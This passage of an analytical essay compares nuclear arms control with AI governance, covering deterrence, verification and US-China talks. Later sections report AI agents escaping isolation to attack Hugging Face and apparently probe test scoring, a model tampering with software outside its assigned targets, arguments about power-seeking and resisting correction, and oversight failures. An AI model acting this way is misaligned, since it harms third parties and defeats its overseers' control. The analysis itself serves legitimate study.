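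Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that the whole mechanism works (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). He gives a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance of effective Chinese sabotage at 60 percent, and if that happens, the chance of an American retreat at 60 percent. These numbers are personal judgments, and the second covers only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. That leaves out what would be MAIM's greatest success, in which the threat alone makes the American government hold back. His 25 percent figure may therefore understate the chance that the threat restrains anyone.

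### Could anyone see the danger coming?

A state that wants to stop a rival just before it succeeds has to know how close the rival is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state could know this. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms are harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less equipment than expected. Progress could also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or take place across many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a project is also hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

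Arnold worries that a state might miss the decisive advance, or attack a data center meant only to serve ordinary customers. The missile gap is a warning about the second mistake. If U.S. policy had been to attack any rival about to gain a decisive lead, the inflated estimates of early 1960 could have served as grounds for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that an AI race would produce dangerous misjudgments even without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication and inspection would reduce these misjudgments. This is fair for inspection, but governments could adopt inspection without the threat of attack, and mistakes will do more harm when a government considers a rival's AI lead an act of war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

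Another dispute is over how much time rivals would have to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies rivals' ability to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time as a key assumption. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI argued that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response. They answer that most projections range from months to years. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify an attack. MAIM therefore works only if progress is slow enough for rivals to react but too fast for them to keep up, since rivals that can keep up have no reason to attack.

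*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also points out that the projects must be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level of security, since a government that can get in to sabotage a model can often steal it too.

Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Better chips and algorithms will let developers reach a given level of capability with less equipment, which will be easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point. It adds that both deterrence and an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear war, but cannot determine which would raise it more. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the time limit and want MAIM to last only until states can agree on better verification.

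Other critics would rather protect countries from the effects of a rival's AI. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while staying competitive and making their own infrastructure harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and on countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. These plans resemble Cold War deterrence more than MAIM does, since they try to make a first strike useless. They also conflict with MAIM over infrastructure, which Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and harden, while Hendrycks and Khoja would see extreme hardening as a sign of hostile intentions. However, resilience gives little protection if superintelligence is as powerful as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

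### Does racing undermine the country that races?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reason for racing to build superintelligence is also the reason the race would fail. The United States would race because superintelligence might give it a decisive military advantage. If China believes this too, it may attack before the United States succeeds. If the United States builds it first, it must control a system more powerful than any army, after leaving itself little time to learn how. And if it does control the system, the few people in charge would have that power over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman call this combination of dangers the Manhattan Trap.

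The argument's weakness is that the three dangers shrink along with the advantage. If superintelligence turned out to be merely very useful, China would have less reason to attack and the system's owners would have less power at home, but there would also be less reason to hurry. The argument therefore works well against people who want to race because they expect AI to decide the balance of power, but is less persuasive to someone who expects ordinary economic gains.

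They conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. A simple example shows the difference. Each number is how much the United States values an outcome.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **US races** | 2 | 1 |

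If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when *p* is above one-half. If Americans decide that winning alone is more dangerous and lower its value from 2 to 1, that threshold falls to one-third. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough. But if Americans value winning alone at 4, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma, and verification can't make restraint the better choice because racing is better whatever China does.

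President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a value closer to 4 than to 1. Calling the situation a trust dilemma is therefore partly a claim about what governments should believe. Evidence that superintelligence would escape control could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but so far such evidence has not persuaded the president.

### What governments have done by late 2026

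Official rhetoric has moved closer to the Manhattan Project than policy has. Katzke and Futerman wrote in April 2025 that the United States seemed to be heading toward a crash program, citing export controls on chips, President Biden's order to speed up AI infrastructure construction, and Trump's support for Stargate. None of these was a government project to build AGI, and Stargate was privately funded. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data for AI-assisted research. Genesis is a government program, but it is meant to accelerate science, and it did not merge the AI companies or take over their models.

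The commission's proposal has not produced a publicly known AGI program, and the leading American companies still compete with one another and have their own investors and customers. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. The parts of his plan that most resemble the Manhattan Project, a merged team at a secure site under government direction, have not appeared.

China's published plans focus on spreading the use of AI. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which no decisive defeat is approaching, while American officials assume they can stay ahead. Neither government appears to have adopted MAIM or told the other which AI project it would attack. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 could carry the kind of warnings Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, but its existence doesn't mean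 either side has threatened sabotage.

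## The Baruch Plan and the 1963 test ban as models for AI agreements

Instead of threatening sabotage, as MAIM requires, rival governments can agree to limit a dangerous technology. The Baruch Plan of 1946, proposed within a year of Hiroshima, would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but it failed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had the much smaller aim of stopping some nuclear tests, and the countries that signed it have kept to it almost completely.

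### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful, and the State Department needed a proposal. Under Secretary Dean Acheson chaired the committee in charge, which gave the main work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who later chaired the American AEC. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them, supplied many of the ideas.

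The consultants proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under license. The consultants rejected the more obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can be used to produce power or bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. Each government would also want to be the closest to a bomb if the agreement collapsed.

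This would have made the inspectors' job much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, and finding one would prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on their own territory.

The consultants were too hopeful in thinking that engineers could "denature" uranium and plutonium, altering them so that they would work as fuel but not in a bomb. They were wrong about plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, the kind that was supposed to be useless for weapons.

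### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of the authority's powers but added swift penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson thought this change did nothing to strengthen the treaty, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. He also thought it would probably lead the Soviets to reject the plan.

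Baruch told the UN commission on June 14, 1946, that once a system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and set up controls later. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. If inspection came first, the Soviets would open their territory and halt their program while the Americans still had bombs. If disarmament came first, the Americans would destroy their stockpile, about nine bombs at the time, and rely on a closed country's promise. Moving in stages could reduce the exposure but not remove it, because American scientists would still know how to build a bomb after the United States gave up its last one.

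Stalin had ordered a crash program of his own in August 1945. The first Soviet reactor started up on December 25, 1946, and a few days later the UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote meant little without Soviet agreement. Gromyko later objected that an American-led majority on the authority could decide what industry the Soviet Union was allowed to build. The objection was convenient for a government already building a bomb, but the United Nations did have an American-led majority in 1947.

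David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes Stalin as determined to have his own atomic bomb. If that is right, Baruch's changes made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but he would probably have refused the original version too.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe study the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI. They find that radical proposals for international control can win broad support when people fear a technology, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical." An American official could back the Baruch Plan because he wanted international control, or because he expected the Soviets to refuse it and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that secrecy may do harm, that the public may favor cooperation but is easy to manipulate, and that technical experts can have great influence if they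 understand politics. Oppenheimer and his colleagues shaped the plan but then lost control of it to Baruch.

One episode is enough to support these warnings, but it can't show which plan, if any, would have succeeded, because Stalin might have rejected them all. The warning about tenuous support also applies to the AI companies' endorsement of their employees' letter on pacing.

The dispute over who moves first would take a different form today. Neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence to destroy, which makes an early agreement easier than it was in 1946. But a freeze would preserve the large American lead in computing power. China could ask for chips before it admits inspectors, while the United States could ask for inspections before relaxing its export controls.

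### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country that sets them off. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, and a member can withdraw on three months' notice.

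The three governments had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958, but had failed to agree on one because underground explosions were hard to detect. A bomb in the open air gives off a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that can look like those of a small earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that about 180 listening posts could identify most underground explosions above 5 kilotons. New American tests soon suggested that this was too optimistic. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its seismic waves 300 times weaker. An American experiment in a salt cavity in 1966 found that they were weaker by a factor of about 70, enough to make a 20-kiloton bomb look like one of 0.3 kilotons.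 But a country that wanted to cheat this way would have had to dig an enormous cavity in secret.

Only a visit to the site could settle whether a suspected underground test had taken place. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The treaty avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests.

By then many people wanted atmospheric tests to stop. In 1954 fallout from Castle Bravo had sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Radioactive strontium from the tests fell on pastures and reached children through milk, and researchers in St. Louis found it in baby teeth. Fallout gave each government a reason to stop testing whatever its rival did, because its own citizens were breathing and eating the debris.

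The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. In June 1963 their governments set up a hotline, and Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a vigorous underground testing program and readiness to resume atmospheric tests.

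The treaty blocked the development of very high-yield weapons, even though the Pentagon had set a requirement for one that March. The largest American underground test, in Alaska in 1971, yielded just under 5 megatons at a depth of 5,875 feet. The depth needed to contain an explosion grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a 50-megaton bomb would have needed a shaft about 2.4 miles deep and wide enough to fit the bomb.

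Arsenals kept growing after the 1963 treaty. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967, and the Soviet one grew from about 4,000 in 1963 to about 40,000 in the 1980s. About four-fifths of American Cold War tests and more than two-thirds of Soviet ones took place underground. France and China did not sign the treaty, and China tested in the air until 1980. Some underground tests also sent debris across borders, and in 1965 debris from a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan drifted over Japan. The Americans complained, but neither side withdrew from the treaty.

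### Why one agreement held

The atmospheric tests banned in 1963 were almost impossible to hide, and countries lost little by giving them up because their designers could keep testing underground. Under the Baruch Plan, a secret bomb program would have been hard to detect, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up the bomb itself.

A simple calculation shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose that a country gains *G* if it violates an agreement in secret and loses *L* if others catch it in time to respond, and that they catch it with probability *d*. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, so it does better to comply when

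*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a government would gain a ninth as much from cheating as it would lose by getting caught, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it, but if it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the chance has to be above 90 percent. Governments can therefore accept weak verification when they ban an activity they hardly need, but they need nearly perfect verification to ban one they consider decisive.

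Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and circumstances had also changed between them. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and neither feared that the treaty would leave it defenseless. They had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to learn from further tests.

Under this formula, an agreement on superintelligence would need very strong verification if a government expects it to bring lasting dominance. That government will see an enormous *G*, and perhaps a small *L*, because a rival that discovers a finished superintelligence may be unable to punish its owner. If the government instead thinks the system would escape its control, *G* is small or negative, and much weaker verification would be enough.

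### Counting chips instead of uranium

A nuclear bomb needs material that is hard to make, and inspectors rely on this. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors weigh and measure such material to check whether any is missing. AI developers need chips instead, and some of what they make with those chips is much easier to move than plutonium.

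| | Can inspectors count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can someone hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Yes, by weight | No | The metal is easy to hide, but most plants that make it are not |
| AI chips | Yes, if the count starts at the factory | Only with a very advanced factory | Yes, in small numbers |
| Data centers | Yes, if they are large | No | Hard for the largest, easy for a few hundred chips |
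| Model weights | No | Yes, perfectly and cheaply | Yes, on a portable drive |
| Training methods | No | Yes, by explaining them | Yes, in a researcher's memory |

Uranium is harder to monitor than this makes it look. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment effort alongside its declared sites. Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments revealed it in 2009, before it was operating.

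Chips are the most promising thing to count, because only a few factories can make the best ones. But a register started now would miss the many chips that smugglers have already moved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

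China's own chip industry will also affect what a register can cover. AsiaOne reports that Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the Nvidia H200, the best chip China may buy under license, because Chinese companies are trying to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such restrictions may slow China down, but they also give it more reason to make chips in factories that no foreign inspector has visited.

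### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how inspectors could check what known chips are doing. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such a system to concentrate power, and that many of the devices don't exist yet or lack serious testing. The consultants of 1946 overrated denatured plutonium as a safeguard, which is a reason to insist on testing these devices.

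If a monitoring device works, inspectors need not examine every chip. Suppose a country uses 1 percent of its registered chips for forbidden training. Inspectors who check 300 registered chips at random have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation. But this calculation doesn't cover unregistered chips, which a government intending to cheat would use instead.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

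An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit, a hidden cluster of 100 about ten months, and one of 1,000 about a month. A thousand chips use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which would not stand out in an industrial city. So the threshold is low enough to stop small owners from breaking the rule by accident, but inspectors would have to find fairly small secret sites.

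Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is needed because better methods can replace chips, but it is the hardest part to enforce because a few people can work on an idea without special equipment. They believe the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it now, but admit that new development methods could weaken it and that the political will does not exist.

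### A delay until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Eli Lifland, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Verification may get harder over a delay that long. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve about twenty times between July 2026 and the start of 2040, falling by a factor of about a million. A training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take 10¹⁸, which one H100 could do in less than an hour.

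Progress would almost certainly be slower than that under a treaty, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and nobody knows whether the trend would last that long. But even if each halving took four times as long, the requirement would fall about thirtyfold by 2040. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller clusters. Test bans, by contrast, became easier to verify over a similar period. Seismologists improved their instruments so much that in 2006 an international network detected North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton.

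### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the two countries announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

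It is unclear whether the working session that Trump and Xi had promised took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27, but by early December neither government seems to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but that was a separate meeting. Bessent had expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful, but it would not limit either country's AI development.

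Trump went further on November 20, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had opposed regulation, and reports that he gave no details. It adds that he was under pressure over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If people come to blame AI for such outages, this could build support for limits, as fallout did in the 1950s. However, outages may only make people want better security, whereas fallout made them want to stop a particular kind of test.

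The two leaders' most specific agreement is that humans must take part in major military decisions. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. A violation would be nearly impossible to detect, since outsiders cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or merely approved it. The understanding could still hold in peacetime, when commanders give up little by keeping their own authority, but in a war they might give up a lot. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, and that commanders under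 pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, which also did not limit weapons. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that the two governments might use the channel to warn each other when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China more to lose from any agreement to stop.

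### The White House accord

The United States doesn't yet require the incident reports that Triolo has in mind, but American companies have made some voluntary promises. In September Trump signed an accord on internal controls for AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met by then to review compliance.

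These dates will make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the auditor found anything. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor also has some influence over how hard the auditor looks. The signatories have commercial reasons to keep their models from breaking into other people's computers, so they give up very little and most will probably comply. China would learn nothing from the arrangement that it could use to verify a treaty. The milestones CNA lists include no duty to report an incident to the government, so American officials could still learn of one too late to warn Beijing.

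## Differences that cut across all the cases

The table lists the seven nuclear cases, the main lesson people draw from each, the cause behind that lesson, and how far the same cause operates in AI.

| Nuclear case | Lesson for AI | Cause it rests on | Does the cause exist in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The German bomb and the missile gap | Make sure a rival is racing before you race | Secrecy and fear kept false estimates alive | Partly. Anyone can test released Chinese models, but not China's plans |
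| The hydrogen bomb decision | Fear of a rival defeats experts who advise restraint | One president could order the work | The fear exists, but companies decide what to build |
| Sundial | People will work on something that could ruin its owner | A struggling laboratory needed a bold project, and the danger was years away | Yes for the incentive. People disagree about the danger |
| Requests for bigger bombs | Users will refuse a system that is too dangerous | Falling returns to yield, and harm to the user | Weakly. Unreliable AI does harm its users |
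| The RAND retirement plan | Insiders' savings show what they believe | People who expect no future gain little by saving | Yes, but people who expect abundance also stop saving |
| The Manhattan Project and deterrence | Governments should build AI themselves, or threaten rivals who do | Only a state could pay for the bomb, and nobody could mistake a nuclear attack | Mostly not. Companies can pay, and sabotage is ambiguous |
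| The Baruch Plan and the test ban | Agreements hold if cheating shows and complying costs little | Tests were visible, and governments could do without them | Inspectors can count chips but not ideas, and governments disagree about the cost |

Most answers in the last column are qualified, often for the same reasons. Private companies build and sell AI. An AI system can act without an operator. Nobody knows how to calculate AI's dangers in advance, and no single event has shown the world what they are.

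### Who builds, and who pays

The US government ordered hydrogen bombs, paid for them and was the only customer. Its contractors did not always expect a profit. DuPont built the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs and a fee of one dollar.

AI companies have paying customers. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue, what it would earn in a year at its current rate of sales, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported a figure near $70 billion, though its sources were anonymous. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure as more than $65 billion at the end of July, also from an unnamed source.

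After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 24 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, although some of it pays for data centers that do work other than AI. The Pentagon is a small customer by comparison. Its budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

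A government that stops a weapons program saves money, but a company that stops improving its product loses sales to competitors. If a company with $70 billion in annual revenue held back a new model for 90 days and permanently lost a tenth of its business, it would give up $7 billion a year. If its rivals had to wait too, its customers would have no better model to switch to, and most of the loss would disappear. The one-tenth figure is invented, but the example shows why companies that want a slower pace ask for rules that bind everyone.

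Customers can also punish carelessness. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this argument about self-driving cars. Waymo, which they consider the most careful of four companies, also leads in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, while Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to commercial success. Four companies are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because a crash is easy to trace to the car.

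They offer social media as a contrasting case. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation systems do, so the market has put little pressure on companies to make those systems safer. Competition for customers should therefore make AI companies careful about failures that people can see and trace to a product, but it gives them much less reason to prevent harm that spreads slowly or falls on people who aren't customers.

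Companies can also spend money to influence the government that regulates them. Livermore had no political fund, but Transformer reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched one that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

### A bomb does not act by itself

In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, but a Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from doing so. A bomb can go off by accident, but it can't try to get around its safeguards, as an AI system might.

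AI agents have looked for ways around their restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

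OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The attack is therefore less surprising than it would have been if their task had nothing to do with hacking. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can break out of restrictions and work together in ways their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that they want power or would resist being switched off.

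Past arms races carried the risks of losing to a rival and of starting a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race adds the risk of losing control of the technology itself. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train an AI system by rewarding what it does, but they mostly do not know why it does it.
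2. Many different goals would produce the same good behavior in training, so the system may have a goal nobody intended.
3. More resources and continued operation would help it achieve almost any goal.
4. A sufficiently capable system may therefore seek power and resist correction, even if it has nothing against people.

The last step is the most doubtful, since a system that would benefit from power won't necessarily pursue it. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that this danger is large or that it doesn't exist. They also see a risk of conflict before any system becomes superintelligent. People might fear that an AI system was about to gain an advantage over them, and the system might expect them to shut it down, so each would have a reason to act first.

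AI also differs from a bomb in that it can help design its successor. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervise that work and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still choose what to work on. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

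These figures come from companies that benefit from appearing far ahead, and code is only part of research. Suppose programming takes 40 percent of a research team's time and AI does it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 64 percent as long as before, so research goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if programming took no time, the speedup would be only about 1.7 times. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to choose good experiments and interpret the results correctly.

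Independent evidence on that is weaker than the companies' figures. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Two case studies cannot establish the limits of a technology that changes within months, but together with OpenAI's figures they suggest that late in 2026 AI was speeding up research that people still had to direct.

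### Calculating the danger in advance

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could destroy the world. According to the technology site Hackaday, he thought the heat might make hydrogen nuclei in the air and water fuse, releasing energy that might cause more fusion until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere. Physicists also considered reactions between nitrogen nuclei, since air is mostly nitrogen.

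Such a reaction can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin found that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. To come near the danger zone, a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and even then another process would have carried energy out of the heated air. Hackaday dates their report to six months before the first atomic test, which took place in July 1945. But the version Los Alamos later released is dated August 1946, so it records an answer that physicists had largely reached before the test. It ends by recommending further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor.

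The three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that people often cite is a limit Arthur Compton supposedly set, not the physicists' estimate of the risk. It comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. The 1946 report gives no probability, and its method of comparing two rates does not produce one. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Hans Bethe replied that there had been no such chance, because fusion needs great pressure and neither the air nor the sea provides it.

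Good physicists could also get a fusion calculation badly wrong, as they did with the Castle Bravo test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would produce tritium from the lighter form, lithium-6, and that the tritium would then fuse. They expected the heavier form, lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium and released more neutrons.

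Bravo's designers had to calculate the yield accurately, and neglecting one reaction was enough to make their answer wrong. The physicists who studied the atmosphere only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, and they deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen would react. A mistake could have changed their conclusion only if it was larger than the remaining margin.

AI developers have nothing like either calculation. They can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they use more computing power, but not which abilities the model will gain or what it will do with them. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. In May 2025 he told The Guardian that his own calculation gave 90 percent.

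*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games. The models were rated on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 on that scale, the stronger player should win about ten points out of eleven. With that gap, the supervisor succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debate game and less than 14 percent in the other three.

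This is a real attempt at measurement, but it does not support the 90 percent figure the way the wartime calculation supported its conclusion. Nitrogen obeys the same laws in a laboratory as in the sky, but nobody knows whether a model that deceives its supervisor in a game would do so in a company with logs, passwords and suspicious engineers, or whether developers would let such a large gap develop.

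Tests of particular models have the same limitation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that others rely on, outside its assigned targets, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulations ran without OpenAI's usual filters. The figures are useful for comparing the two models under the same conditions, but they don't show how often either would do this in actual use or whether people could stop it.

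That leaves expert opinion. The six experts Business Insider interviewed in November 2026 gave estimates ranging from 15 to 99.9 percent, for different disasters over different periods. Even 15 percent is 50,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. In his memoirs, Compton wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

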